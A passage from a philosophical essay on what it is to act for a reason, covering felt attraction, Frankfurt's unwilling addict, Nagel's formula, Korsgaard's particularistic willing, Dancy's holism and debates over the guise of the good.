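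The difference, they argue, is that a felt attraction presents its object in a positive light. Seeing that I am turning on a radio and feeling attracted to turning it on are both experiences of the same act, but only the attraction favours doing it over not doing it. A feeling of compulsion does not favour an act either. Someone who feels an irresistible urge to vomit may feel that they are about to vomit without feeling at all positive about it.

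The feeling does not have to be present when the person acts. Someone who dislikes tomatoes can avoid them at a salad bar while deep in conversation, because she would feel averse to them if she thought about eating them. A person also does not need to expect pleasure from what attracts her. People can look forward to a retirement that will bore them, and a craving can be painful. The person does not need to believe that the thing is good, either. On Smithies and Weiss's view, a hungry animal has a reason to look for food even if it has no concept of value.

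They conclude that basic desires, their term for desires a person does not have for any further reason, are feelings of attraction or aversion, or dispositions to have such feelings. On this theory, Radio Man has neither a reason nor a basic desire to turn on radios. They accept that the theory allows someone to want a thing without any tendency to pursue it. Adapting an example from David Lewis, they imagine a madman who is horrified by pain but always moves towards it. They think he wants to avoid pain, and has good reason to, though he never tries.

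Shaw (2020), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, doubts that the feeling of attraction itself gives a reason to act. He imagines a device that interferes with how someone's brain normally produces attractions and makes him feel attracted to acquiring saucers of mud. The attraction feels exactly like an ordinary one, but Shaw thinks it does nothing to make getting the mud rational. By contrast, pain caused by nerve damage still gives someone a reason to take a painkiller, even though its cause is abnormal.

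The device is not a clear counterexample, because Smithies and Weiss are asking what is rational given the agent's information. If the man knows nothing about the device, he has as much information as somebody whose attraction arose in the normal way, so it would be strange to call only one of them irrational. The comparison with pain matters more. Pain is bad to have, so it gives a reason to get rid of it wherever it came from. An attraction to mud makes the mud seem worth having, which it may not be. It is therefore at least as natural to treat a felt attraction as a sign that something is worth pursuing as to treat it as what makes the pursuit worthwhile. Smithies and Weiss partly agree, since they say that feeling positively about an action gives one a reason to believe it has some value.

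Shaw suggests that an attraction helps make an action rational because of the attraction's function. Following Peter Railton, he describes a system that makes people expect good things of what attracts them and reduces their motivation when they are disappointed. When the system works normally, it tends to lead people to things that are good for them, such as warmth, sweet food and company. This would explain why an attraction produced by a brain device has less authority. It would also mean that people cannot tell just from how an attraction feels whether it gives them a reason.

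### Feeling like it

Chang sometimes wants to turn a cartwheel as she walks down the pavement. The idea just appeals to her, and she does not think she has any reason to do it. She argues that this attraction is neither a mere urge nor a judgement about value. On her account, an urge such as sleepiness has a feel but is not an attitude towards anything, whereas her attraction is an attitude towards turning a cartwheel. We can sensibly ask what reasons she has to want to turn one, even if she has none, but not what reasons she has to be sleepy.

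Chang argues against philosophers who think that only the value of what we want can give us reasons. According to the argument she attacks, which Tanyi sets out in *Reason and Desire*, desires cannot provide reasons because they rest on reasons, which they pass on but cannot add to. Chang replies that some desires do not rest on reasons. For example, a diabetic can feel attracted to a piece of chocolate cake while knowing that he dislikes the taste and that one bite will put him in a coma. This is convincing as an account of attraction, but it shows only that one argument against reasons from desire fails, since an attraction that does not depend on any reason may not provide one either.

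In *Feeling Like It* (2021), Tamar Schapiro examines what she calls "the moment of drama", when someone feels like doing something but has not yet decided whether to do it. She asks how we can be partly passive towards our inclinations, since we do not decide to have them, and yet move ourselves when we act on them. Her answer is that an inclination comes from a part of us that does not reason but is active in the way an animal is. For Chang, feeling like turning a cartwheel can already count in favour of turning one. Schapiro leaves more to the person, who still has to decide whether to go along with the feeling. This seems to fit the diabetic better, since he can notice that he is drawn to the cake without finding anything in its favour.

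### The unwilling addict

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it. The addict wants to take the drug and also wants not to take it, and he wants the second desire to move him. But the desire for the drug is too strong. Frankfurt held that this addict can truthfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own, and that he takes it against his will.

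On the dispositional theory, Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug, since he does what he believes will get it for him. He can still take it for a reason even though he disowns the desire. If he takes it to stop the misery of withdrawal, that is his motivating reason, and he can give it while wishing that it had not moved him. Frankfurt was asking what makes a person's will free, and someone can act for a reason without acting freely in this sense.

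The case is harder if the addict no longer expects any relief or pleasure. Shaw cites work by Richard Holton and Kent Berridge, who argue that addictive drugs interfere with the brain's dopamine system, so that people feel strongly attracted to a drug even as the attraction depends less and less on how much they expect to enjoy it. An addict in this state resembles Radio Man, except that he also feels attracted to what he is disposed to do. Smithies and Weiss would presumably say that his craving still gives him a reason to take the drug, though he has much better reasons not to. But it is at least as plausible that he has a reason to get rid of the craving, because it is unpleasant, and a reason to take the drug only if taking it would help him do that.

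### Patients who used whatever was put before them

In 1983 the neurologist François Lhermitte reported on patients with frontal lobe damage. He put everyday objects in front of them without telling them to do anything. A patient given a glass and a jug of water would pour some water and drink it, and a patient given several pairs of spectacles in turn might put on one pair over another. Lhermitte called this utilisation behaviour. When he asked the patients why they did it, they said they thought they had to use the objects because he had held them out to them.

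This is an intelligible answer to "Why?", and if it is true, the patients had a motivating reason. They may have taken Lhermitte to be making a silent request, as people often do with doctors. But Tim Shallice and colleagues (1989) later described a patient who used objects that happened to be lying nearby when he was supposed to be doing something else. Nobody had offered him these objects, so a supposed request would not explain what he did.

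The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* (2025) distinguishes two parts of desire that may not occur together in such patients. One represents how valuable an option is, and can be correct or incorrect. The other is an automatic motor urge, which leads to action unless something inhibits it. If frontal damage weakens the inhibition, seeing a jug might cause someone to pour even though he does not want water. Such a patient would not even meet the dispositional definition of wanting to pour, because he need not be disposed to look for a jug in the next room. He is much more like the Radio Man whose arm shoots out as he passes a radio.

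### When reasons leave several options open

An attraction may also help determine what someone does when she already has a reason to act. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that our reasons usually support several options, none more strongly than the rest. If so, they do not explain why we choose one of these options over another. Bridges (2023), in *Beyond ‘Rationalism’*, reconstructs how Raz concluded that something else must complete the explanation. Raz suggested that this might be a want in a "thick" sense, an attachment that reason does not require.

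Raz gave the example of someone who is offered a banana or a pear and has equally good reason to take either. If she wants the banana but takes the pear, he thought, she acts irrationally, so in this case her want functions as a reason, though a very peculiar one. Scanlon made a similar concession about choosing a route to his office because he felt like it. Chang thinks these philosophers have conceded too much to go on denying that desires provide reasons. She imagines Buridan's ass, the donkey that stands between two identical bales of hay, feeling like having the one on the left. If it goes right, Chang thinks, we would look for a reason strong enough to counteract the one its attraction gave it to go left.

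Shaw agrees that going right would be puzzling, but he explains it differently. It would also be puzzling if someone believed that P, and that if P then Q, but did not conclude that Q. We would suspect she was tired or distracted. Similarly, if someone is drawn to one of two equally good options and takes the other, we may suspect that something has interfered with the way attraction normally leads to action, without supposing that her attraction was a reason. Shaw's explanation seems at least as good as Chang's, since a person who takes the pear still gets a good piece of fruit and has not obviously chosen badly.

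Sometimes no attraction breaks the tie. In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser used "picking" for selections such as taking one of many identical cans of soup from a supermarket shelf, and reserved "choosing" for cases in which the person prefers one option to the others. The shopper has a reason to take a can but no reason to take this one in particular. They thought that someone who picks acts, in a way, like a device that selects at random. The shopper is still able to take a can, and we would not say that she took the soup for no reason.

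Bridges argues that Raz was wrong to look for something to complete the explanation. Bridges baked a cake for a neighbour. His reason was to thank the neighbour for his kindness, and this explains why he baked it even if there is no answer to why he did not buy a bottle of wine, which would have done just as well. A person can see a reason for doing one thing without seeing a reason against the alternatives. Bridges is right, though people sometimes want to know why someone did one thing and not another, and then "I just felt like it" can be a true and useful answer.

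So an attraction can settle which option a person takes whether or not it is a reason. If two jars hold flour and the baker reaches for the blue one because it draws her, her reason for taking a jar is that she needs flour, and the attraction explains why she took the blue one. The woman who is drawn to a blue jar but has no use for anything in it has no such reason, only the attraction. Chang's donkey has a reason to eat, but the two bales are exactly the same, and it is drawn to the left one without being drawn to anything about it.

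## Why reasons cite features that other things could share

The donkey's two identical bales suggest a further condition on acting for a reason. A person who gives a feature of something as her reason treats that feature as counting in its favour, and other things could have the feature too. The argument goes like this:

1. To go for x for the reason that it is F is to treat being F as counting in favour of going for x.
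2. If being F counts in favour of going for x, it also counts in favour of going for anything else that is F, unless some difference explains why it does not.
3. So someone who goes for x for the reason that it is F must accept one of two things about any other F thing, y. Either there is something to be said for going for y, or some difference between x and y explains why there is not.

Suppose the woman says she picked up the jar because it is blue, and her friend holds up another blue jar. If she answers that the second jar would have done just as well, or that it is the wrong shade, blue could still be her reason. But if she has no interest in the second jar and sees no relevant difference between the two, then "it's blue" only identifies the jar she picked up, as pointing would, without explaining why she picked it up.

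The argument does not require her to want the second jar, since one may be enough for her or the second may belong to someone else. It also does not require her to have thought about other jars when she crossed the room.

### Nagel's formula

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel stated the idea formally in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He held that a reason is a predicate R that makes the following true:

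For all persons p and all events A, if A is R, then p has a prima facie reason to promote A.

R stands for a description, such as "will make someone happy", p for any person, and A for any act, event or circumstance. Drinking a beer ten seconds from now and someone's being in good health are examples of A from Buckland's *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy*. "Prima facie" means that other reasons may outweigh this one. Nagel used "promote" broadly, to cover both doing A and doing something without which A would not happen.

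The description R can mention p, the person who has the reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, I have a reason to phone a friend because it would make her happy. If R is "will make someone happy", I have just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy the call equally. If R is "will make p's friend happy", my reason doesn't extend to the stranger, but everyone else has the same kind of reason to phone their own friends. Philosophers now call a reason agent-relative if its description has to mention p in this way, and agent-neutral if it does not. Even an egoist can accept Nagel's formula, with "will benefit p" as R.

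The woman's answer that the jar is blue leaves out part of her reason. If R in the formula were "is picking up something blue", everybody would have some reason to pick up every blue thing. Hardly anyone believes that, so her full reason is probably something like "gives p a colour that p enjoys looking at".

Nagel's formula does not by itself guarantee that other things could share the feature. R could be "is picking up this very jar", which is true of only one jar. To exclude this, we have to add that R must not name or point to any individual. Raz made this a condition on the properties that explain why something is good. The condition needs its own defence, since some people seem to value a thing for being that very thing.

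Nagel's formula is also about normative reasons. The corresponding claim about motivating reasons is that the agent treats R as if the formula were true of it.

### Willing for one occasion only

In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (1999) argues that no one can act for a reason that applies only to this jar, on this occasion, and has no implications for anything else. She calls acting for such a reason particularistic willing.

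Korsgaard allows that people's principles can be very specific, and that they can adopt a new one on each occasion, because occasions differ. A principle also does not have to anticipate every exception. We think that striking a match lights it, other things being equal, and if it does not light, we look for an explanation, such as a gust of wind. Similarly, wanting to be a doctor is a reason to become one, provided that society needs doctors. Korsgaard calls such principles provisionally universal, because we are prepared to revise them when we meet an exception.

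Acting on whatever one happens to feel like doing is not particularistic willing either. Korsgaard describes Jeremy, a student who sits down to revise for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. A book in a shop window attracts him, but before he reaches it he meets a friend, who suggests a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home before the beer arrives, in too much pain to study. A person who lives like this may still have a principle, which is to do whatever he is inclined to do. A particularistic willer would have no principle. She would act on a particular impulse without regarding it as an impulse of any kind, and her choice would imply nothing about what to do next time.

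Her argument has four steps:

1. To act is to regard oneself, and not one's desires, as the cause of what one does.
2. To do this, one must identify with the principle by which one chooses among one's desires.
3. A particularistic willer has no such principle, so she can identify only with the desire she is acting on at the moment.
4. So nothing distinguishes her from the desires at work in her, and she does not act at all.

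In *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, Garnett (2011) quotes Korsgaard, who describes what would be left as "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses".

The second step is the most doubtful. Korsgaard defends it by imagining a woman who wants to do both A and B but can do only one. If the woman regarded the principle that favours A as just another force inside her, she would be watching a fight that A happened to win. Korsgaard concludes that she has to regard the principle as her own. Garnett replies that she could equally regard a desire as her own, such as a desire to be moved by her wish to do A. Korsgaard might say that the woman can always step back from this desire and ask whether to endorse it. But she can step back from a principle too, and in practice people stop reflecting at some point and act.

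Garnett supports this with an example from Frankfurt. A mother concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption, but when it is time to sign the papers, she cannot bring herself to do it. She has not changed her mind about the reasons. She wants to keep this child, and she wants that desire to move her. She need not wish that other mothers would do the same, or that she would do the same with another child. Garnett sees no reason to deny that she is acting.

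Korsgaard considers a similar challenge in a footnote, where the particularistic willer says of each impulse, "I am the one who acts on that incentive." Korsgaard replies that "that incentive" can only mean the one the willer is acting on now, so the thought is empty. Garnett answers that a person can think of something as an instance of a kind and still want only that instance. A child knows that his blanket is a blanket, but he does not want another, even one exactly like it.

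Commenters on *Willing and Normativity* (Smith 2005), a blog post defending Korsgaard's argument, raised a simpler doubt. One asks why a person could not just be a conglomeration of impulses, perhaps with other things added, who might be fickle but would still be a person. Another describes correcting a misspelling with no thought of any future misspellings. This second example is less of a problem for Korsgaard, because a principle can guide someone who is not thinking about it. The commenter admits to a general aversion to misspellings and would presumably correct the next one too.

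Garnett is right that the mother in Frankfurt's example acts, so Korsgaard has not shown that every action needs a universal principle. But the mother is not a counterexample to the claim that reasons are general, because she seems to act intentionally, and from something she cares about deeply, without acting for a reason. She thinks her reasons favour signing and offers none for refusing. If she did offer one, such as that the child needs her, it could apply to other mothers and children. The argument about the second blue jar does not depend on Korsgaard's account of what makes somebody an agent.

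### When a feature counts the other way

Dancy objects to the second premise of the argument about the jars. He defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature can favour an action in one situation and be irrelevant, or count against it, in another. The fact that a phone call would please my friend is usually a reason to make it, but perhaps not if he would be taking pleasure in my misfortune. Tsu's example, in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, is that the fact that a statement is a lie usually counts against making it, but may count in favour in a bluffing game. Reasons also do not always add up simply. Strahovnik (2018), in *Raz on Reasons, Principles and Guiding*, recalls the joke in *Annie Hall* about a restaurant where the food is terrible and the portions are too small.

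If Dancy is right, Nagel's formula is false of many ordinary reasons, because "will please someone" can be true of an action without giving anyone a reason to do it. Dancy thinks there is an explanation for such changes in whether a feature counts as a reason. He calls the bluffing game an enabler, a condition that allows a feature to count in favour of an action but is not itself part of the reason for it.

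Raz replied in *The truth in particularism* (2000) that there must be an explanation of why one action is good and another bad. As Strahovnik reconstructs his argument, if the same fact is a reason in one case but not in another, some difference between the cases must explain this. Raz thought this difference is part of the reason itself. People usually give only part of what he called a complete reason, which contains all the facts needed to prove, by a sound deductive argument, that there is a reason to act. The complete reason for phoning my friend would include the fact that his pleasure is innocent, and that complete reason would not count against an action in another case.

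Dancy can insist that the innocence of the pleasure is not part of the reason. Raz objected that something other than our reasons would then help determine whether we ought to act. He thought the considerations that guide our actions cannot differ this much from those by which we judge them. Particularists, who like Dancy doubt that morality consists of principles, answer that nobody could be guided by every relevant fact. Raz responded that many facts guide us implicitly, and that people often know more about their reasons than they can put into words.

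Dancy's way of dividing things up seems more natural for motivating reasons. The baker's reason for taking the jar is that it holds flour. She would put it back if she learned that the flour was full of weevils, but it would be odd to say that the absence of weevils was part of her reason. This does not undermine the argument about the jars, since its second premise already allows for explanatory differences. She can treat flour as a reason to take one jar and not another as long as something about the second jar or the situation makes the difference, even if she can't say straight away what it is. But she cannot hold both that the jars and the situations are alike in every relevant way and that the flour counts in favour of only one of them.

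### Perfect duplicates

Suppose the blue jar belonged to the baker's grandmother, and someone offers to exchange it for a perfect copy with the same glaze and chipped rim. The baker would probably refuse. Most people would also be horrified at an offer to replace their husband or daughter with an exact copy. If reasons are features that other things could share, it is unclear why a copy would not do just as well.

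One answer is that the copy lacks one of the original's features, since it was never in her grandmother's kitchen. In *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, a review of Raz's book of the same name, Harcourt discusses a church that a construction company wants to move a short distance to make room for a road. The church's admirers are outraged, even though the field next door is exactly like the place where it stands. Harcourt argues that what matters is that the church is where it has always been, rather than the particular piece of ground it stands on. Many other buildings share this feature, but the church would lose it if it were moved.

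In "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003), Niko Kolodny similarly argued that my reason for loving someone is our relationship, including the history we share. Unlike her wit or beauty, the relationship explains why I go on loving her when she loses those qualities, and why I do not transfer my love to someone wittier. A relationship is also a general feature, since a parent with two daughters has this reason to love each of them. In Nagel's terms, the reason is agent-relative, because its description mentions the agent's own daughter. A copy of my daughter made this morning would not share our history, even if she seemed to remember it.

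Kolodny's account explains well why we would reject a copy, but a shared history does not always count in something's favour. Harcourt points out that an unmown blade of grass may also be where it has always been, and nobody thinks this makes it good. The baker may have a stain on her carpet that is as old as her attachment to the jar. Something has to explain why the jar's history matters and the stain's does not. Her love for her grandmother is an obvious candidate, but then we can ask what reason she had for that love. Shared history also does little to explain why two people fall in love soon after they meet.

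J. David Velleman, in "Love as a Moral Emotion" (1999), argued that love is a response to a value that all people have simply as persons. On his view, we do not need a special reason to love one person and not another. We love only some people because only some make us vividly aware of this value. A copy of my daughter would also be a person, and so would be just as worthy of love as she is. But Velleman thought that a person's value does not allow for substitutes, so it would be a mistake to treat the copy's worth as a reason to exchange my daughter for the copy.

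Velleman is right to separate these two claims. The conclusion of the argument about the jars is only that there is something to be said for y, not that y can replace x. For example, having a second child who is just as lovable as the first gives parents no reason to give the first away.

Frankfurt went further in *The Reasons of Love* (2004), where he argued that love does not need to be based on reasons. He thought that his children were valuable to him because he loved them, and that his love did not depend on first noticing their value. A lover cares about a particular individual, not an example of a kind, so she can reject the copy just because it is not the man she loves. This seems to fit how many parents feel, since they would find it strange to be asked why they love their children. But some attachments puzzle us. If a man were devoted to a stranger he had glimpsed once on a train,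 we would want to know what he saw in her.

Even if Frankfurt is right about love, a person who loves someone can have ordinary, general reasons for what she does for him. A mother cooks supper because her son is hungry. If she meets another hungry child, she may think she has some reason to feed him too, or she may point out that he has parents of his own. Either way, she treats hunger as a reason. Suppose instead that she can say only "because it's him", and that neither his hunger nor his being her son counts as a reason for her. She is still attached to him and cooks the supper, but she has told us only whom it is for.

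### General responses without reasons

A response can be completely general without being a response to a reason. Korsgaard's match lights whenever someone strikes it, other things being equal, and so does any other match of the same make. A moth that flies to one lamp will fly to another. Radio Man's disposition to turn on radios is just as general.

So the woman could pass her friend's test without acting for a reason. She might be disposed to reach for anything blue, and so reach for the second jar too when he holds it up. Blueness would affect her behaviour in the same way each time, but she would not be treating it as counting in favour of anything.

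The difference is clearer when the pattern breaks down. A match that fails to light may be damp, but it has not made a mistake. Suppose the baker needs two kilos of flour, takes the blue jar because it holds one, and ignores a white jar that holds another. If her friend points this out, she may correct herself and say she overlooked it, or she may explain that she made no mistake because the white jar is her flatmate's. If the woman with the disposition walks past a blue vase without reaching for it, she may be surprised, but she has not overlooked a reason to pick it up. She could overlook one only if she regarded blue as counting in favour of picking things up, whether or not that means seeing something good in it.

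## Whether the agent must see something good in the pursuit

A person can give a general feature of his action as his reason and still leave us baffled. Boswell takes an example from the philosopher Philip Clark, in which a man spray-paints his left shoe to make it slightly heavier than the right one. This feature is general because painting any other left shoe would have the same effect, and so would taping a coin to the heel. We can even suppose that the man treats the extra weight as counting in favour of painting, so that if he found the paint had dried to almost nothing, he would admit his mistake and add another coat. But he has nothing more to say about why he wants a heavier left shoe.

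Defenders of the guise of the good would say that the man has not told us what is good about having one shoe heavier than the other. If they are right, either he sees something good in the extra weight but has not mentioned it, or he is not painting the shoe for a reason.

### What the thesis claims

The idea that an agent must see something good in what she pursues is very old. Raz (2008), in *On the Guise of the Good*, takes as his motto Aristotle's remark that every action and pursuit seems to aim at some good. Medieval philosophers held that we will everything we will *sub ratione boni*, under the aspect of good. Aquinas much more rarely wrote *sub specie boni*, under the appearance of good (Orsi 2026). Willows (2022), in *Good, Actually*, argues that Aristotle and Aquinas were mainly making a metaphysical claim, which modern philosophers have reduced to a claim about intention. The modern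 claim is the relevant one here because it concerns how the agent sees her own action.

Orsi's survey *The Guise of the Good* begins with an example in which he gets up from his desk to put in eye drops because his eyes feel tired. Even if he picks up an irritating solution by mistake, he still sees a point in what he is doing. In the thesis, "good" stands for more specific descriptions, such as pleasant, beneficial, beautiful, morally right or the lesser evil. Someone can see some good in an action while thinking that another would be better, and a wicked person can also see good in what she does. Raz remarks that the thesis fits Hitler more straightforwardly than it fits the neighbourhood grocer, since fanatics seldom doubt the value of what they are doing.

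Alex Gregory prefers a guise of reasons to the guise of the good. On his view, people want to do only what they believe they have normative reason to do. He thinks this fits people who act on what they take to be good reasons without aiming at any good they could specify. Raz thinks a fact can be a reason for an action only if it shows that the action has some value, so for him the two views are nearly equivalent.

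### From guidance by belief to belief in some good

Raz's main argument starts from what agents know about their actions:

1. Someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing.
2. This knowledge is not enough, since people can also know what is merely happening to them. Her beliefs about the action must lead her to do it and guide her until she has finished.
3. If her beliefs about the action lead her to do it in this way, she approves of it in the light of those beliefs.
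4. To approve of something is to think that it has some value.
5. So someone who acts intentionally believes that there is some good in what she is doing.

Raz compares intention to fear. We cannot identify fear just by how it feels, because part of being afraid is believing that one is in danger. Similarly, he thinks that part of having an intention is believing that something about the action is attractive.

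The agent does not have to be thinking of the good in the pursuit at the time. He can believe it is there without thinking of it, just as Raz believes that his mother was 30 when he was born, though he supposes he had not thought of it for twenty years. The agent does not need a philosopher's concept of value either. A miner votes against closing his pit, though he says he has no hope of keeping it open and is voting on principle. He would deny that his vote does any good, but he thinks his principles require it, and Raz counts this as seeing value in the vote.

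Raz's other example is harder. Johnny, a grown man in the bath, slaps the water with his palm because that is what fish do. He would be puzzled to hear that this had value. Raz still thinks Johnny believes there is something good about such play, and admits that the main evidence for this belief is the thesis itself. Raz points out that if Johnny believes his brother is a bachelor, we conclude from that alone that he believes his brother is unmarried. But we can conclude this only because we already know that bachelors are unmarried, so Raz needs his argument to establish the thesis before he can apply it to Johnny.

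The third step of the argument is doubtful. Radio Man's beliefs about where the radios are guide him across the room to the switch, but he need not approve of turning them on.

Raz has a better argument for this step. Suppose that Jill kills a man because she is jealous of him, because she is in a sudden rage, and because she knows that she will inherit his money. All three explanations may be true, but Raz argues that only the inheritance explains why she decides to kill him instead of resisting the pull to do it. She can also weigh the money against other things. If she learned that she would never sleep again, she would pause and have to judge whether the money was still worth it.

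This does distinguish Jill from Radio Man. He may stay out of a room where the radios are wired to explosives, but that could just be one disposition overpowering another, whereas Jill has to judge which consideration matters more. A critic could reply that Jill only has to treat the inheritance as a reason, without also thinking it good. If Ben jumps because it is the only way to save his life, it seems redundant to ask him whether there is any good in that. Raz answers that we tell reasons apart by the goods they involve. If an action will save a man's life and also protect a beautiful picture, there are two reasons for it because it does good in two ways. That seems right, but it shows only that somebody who fully understands reasons must also understand value, not that they think of value, even implicitly, whenever they act for a reason.

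### Judging something good and regarding it as good

Davidson described a cook who adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve the taste. Davidson thought the natural way to express this desire was as a value judgement, such as that improving the taste is desirable. Together with the belief that sage will improve the taste, this judgement supports adding the sage. But Velleman (1992), in a paper also called *The Guise of the Good*, objects, as Copp and Sobel do, that young children want things before they have any concept of value. He adds that we could hardly teach them the concept except by disciplining the desires they already have.

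To avoid this objection, some philosophers hold that goodness belongs to the attitude and not to what the attitude is about. If I believe that it is raining, I already regard that as true. I do not need a second belief that "it is raining" is true, or I would need a third belief about the second, and so on. Similarly, the cook might regard the stew's tasting better as good just by wanting it to taste better, without making any judgement about goodness. Sergio Tenenbaum, who holds such a view, describes desires as appearances of the good.

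Appealing to appearances also helps explain how people can act against their own judgement. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer than the other even after we have measured them. Likewise, smoking may still appear good to a smoker who believes that it is bad in every respect, including the pleasure.

Velleman grants that wanting something involves regarding it as good in some sense, but denies that this amounts to a judgement of its value. Similarly, when I fantasise that I am rich, I regard it as true that I am rich, but the fantasy gives me no grounds for any conclusion. A belief does give me grounds, because it is an attempt to get the truth right, which evidence can correct. Velleman thinks that a desire aims only at what we can attain, not at getting right what is good. This is why we can wish for the impossible but not desire it.

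Velleman illustrates this with shopping lists. One person lists what the household needs, and another lists what she would buy if she won the lottery, to make her bet more exciting. Both lists are headed "Things to buy", but only the household's list gives anybody grounds for going to the shop. Velleman's argument is convincing against the claim that every desire includes a value judgement. It does not refute the guise of the good as a thesis about acting for a reason, because acting for a reason may require more than desire. To refute that thesis, he needs an example of someone who acts for a reason and sees nothing good in the action.

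### Perversity, despair and crockery

Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, says the critics' basic complaint is that the thesis offers a nice, straightforward picture of human action, when human action isn't always straightforward. Michael Stocker, in "Desiring the Bad" (1979), called the thesis "clearly and simply false". His examples include people in foul or desperate moods who want to destroy something because they or others value it.

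Velleman complains that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square". He contrasts this agent with Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe had argued that we can understand Satan if he sees some good in being evil, such as the freedom of a will that submits to nobody. Velleman calls the result "a rather sappy Satan", who still loves liberty and glory and has only changed his mind about how to get them. Velleman thinks Milton's Satan wants evil things because they are evil.

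In Velleman's example, he has suffered a disappointment so bitter that any attempt to improve his life or the world seems absurd. He stays at home, keeps the shades drawn and smashes some crockery because doing so seems utterly worthless. If it seemed good for someone in his condition, he would make a point of not doing it. He is not even trying to feel better, since that would be one more worthwhile project. According to Velleman, his despair is part of his reason for smashing things as well as a cause of it, because smashing things makes sense in light of his despair.

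Someone could be in this state. But the worthlessness of the act does not explain why he smashes crockery, since counting the bathroom tiles would be just as worthless. Smashing suits his mood because it is destructive. A defender of the thesis could say that the man sees something good in an act that fits how things seem to him, even though he would hate to hear it called good. That may be so, but we can understand why a despairing man would want to break things without assuming that he thinks this.

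Rosalind Hursthouse, in "Arational Actions" (1991), discussed things people do out of emotion, such as rumpling the hair of someone they love or tearing at a photograph of someone they hate. A woman who gouges out the eyes in her rival's photograph need not believe that this will hurt her rival or that she will feel better afterwards, and she would not do it if she were calm. Hursthouse concluded that people do such things intentionally but not for a reason. If so, her examples count against the claim that people see some good in everything they do intentionally, but not against the claim that they see some good in whatever they do for a reason.

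### The father who flees

Kieran Setiya objects to the narrower claim. He imagines a father who flees a burning house and neither warns nor rescues his family. The father can say, without contradicting himself, that the danger is his reason for fleeing but not a good reason to flee. The danger would then be his motivating reason, though he does not regard it as a normative one. On Setiya's view, someone who acts for a reason must have a belief about what explains his action, but he needs no view about whether that explanation counts in favour of the action.

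Setiya also argues that any account of intentional action should explain why I generally know that I am doing something when I do it intentionally, and that the guise of the good does not. Believing that I have a good reason to do something is not enough for me to know that I am doing it, because I might believe this and still fail to act. But if I believe that I am doing it for a certain reason, I also believe that I am doing it.

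Raz agrees that people who act intentionally have some explanation of what they are doing, but he thinks Setiya cannot distinguish the right kind of explanation from others. Jill may know that jealousy and rage led her to kill, just as a man may know that he is shouting because he is drunk, though being drunk is not his reason for shouting. Setiya does require more than a true explanation, since he holds that taking something as one's reason is a "desire-like belief" that also moves one to act. Yao still finds his account unsatisfying. In an example from Thomas Nagel, a person who wants a drink puts a coin in a pencil sharpener. Setiya suggests that we can make sense of this if we learn that the person has been conditioned to do it. Yao replies that learning this may make the behaviour look even more mechanical.

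The father may mean that staying alive is good but does not begin to justify abandoning his children, in which case he does see some good in fleeing. If he insists that he sees no good in it, Raz could say that he does but is too ashamed to admit it. Either description could be true of a real person, but we would understand why he ran without knowing which was true of him.

### Coffee for the love of Sophocles

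Raz wrote that he could not choose to have coffee because he loves Sophocles. In "Sympathy for the Devil" (2010), Setiya imagines someone saying that a woman is drinking coffee for this reason. A second person objects that this makes no sense, but the first insists that it does, because "She thinks it is a reason to drink coffee." This reply does not make her action easier to understand. Setiya concludes that an action can be just as baffling when the agent sees it in a favourable light, which undermines the claim that seeing good in an action is what makes it intelligible.

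Boswell agrees that a favourable thought alone does not make an action intelligible. Kneeling in front of the car "seemed to make perfect sense" to Dave, yet he could not explain it to the driver. If seeing kneeling as the thing to do were enough to make it intelligible, he would have had an answer.

Boswell's solution is that the agent must see a specific kind of good in the action. Suppose the woman thinks that drinking coffee honours Sophocles. We may wonder how she came to think so, but we know what she is trying to do. Boswell explains why "It's good" is not enough by comparing action with belief. If someone asks why I believe that the bridge is safe, I cannot answer "Because it's true." Beliefs are supposed to be true, and my reason has to indicate how this one comes to be true. Similarly, an agent who answers "It's good" or "I should" claims that the action is justified without saying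 what justifies it.

He considers three objections:

- Perhaps the thought "I should kneel" is enough as long as it is a thought that someone could sensibly have. Boswell replies that we can make sense of the thought by supposing that Dave believed kneeling was the only way to save five children tied to the road further on. But this works because it adds a specific good, the children's lives.
- A miser may judge that it would be charitable to give his employees a bonus and still see no point in doing it. Boswell replies that the miser accepts that it would be charitable without really recognising the value of charity.
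- It may seem just as strange to think that coffee honours Sophocles as to think that one simply ought to drink it. Boswell replies that the woman has an odd theory of honour, which we could understand if we knew how she came by it. If a man puts a green book on his roof because he feels he ought to have seventeen there, no story about how he came to feel this would show us the point.

His replies to the first and third objections are persuasive. The reply about the miser is weaker, because it is unclear what the miser would have to add to his judgement in order to recognise the value of charity. If he would have to feel some attraction to giving the bonus, that attraction may be what makes giving it intelligible to him.

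Boswell also uses Dave against the view that goodness belongs only to the attitude. If every desire presents its object as good in the same way, then wanting to do something adds nothing to what Dave already had. Tenenbaum could answer that people desire things from particular perspectives. For example, Sue throws stones at another woman's boat out of envy, and her envy makes sense of what she does. But Boswell points out that Sue may not know she is envious, in which case her envy would explain her action to us but not to her. He concludes that the specific good must be part of what the agent has in mind. This brings back the worry about young children, who lack concepts of value. Boswell is optimistic that a mind can represent something as good without having the concept, much as someone might see a shade of colour she has no concept for, but he does not develop the idea.

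### A thesis with exceptions

Raz accepts that people do some things intentionally without seeing any good in them. A woman under post-hypnotic suggestion puts on a dress, takes it off and returns it to the wardrobe. A kleptomaniac steals a tin of gherkins from a supermarket. Both know what they are doing and control their movements, but neither sees any reason to do it. People also run their fingers through their hair while thinking about something else. Raz therefore restricts his thesis to actions done for a purpose and excludes those that are intentional only in how they are performed.

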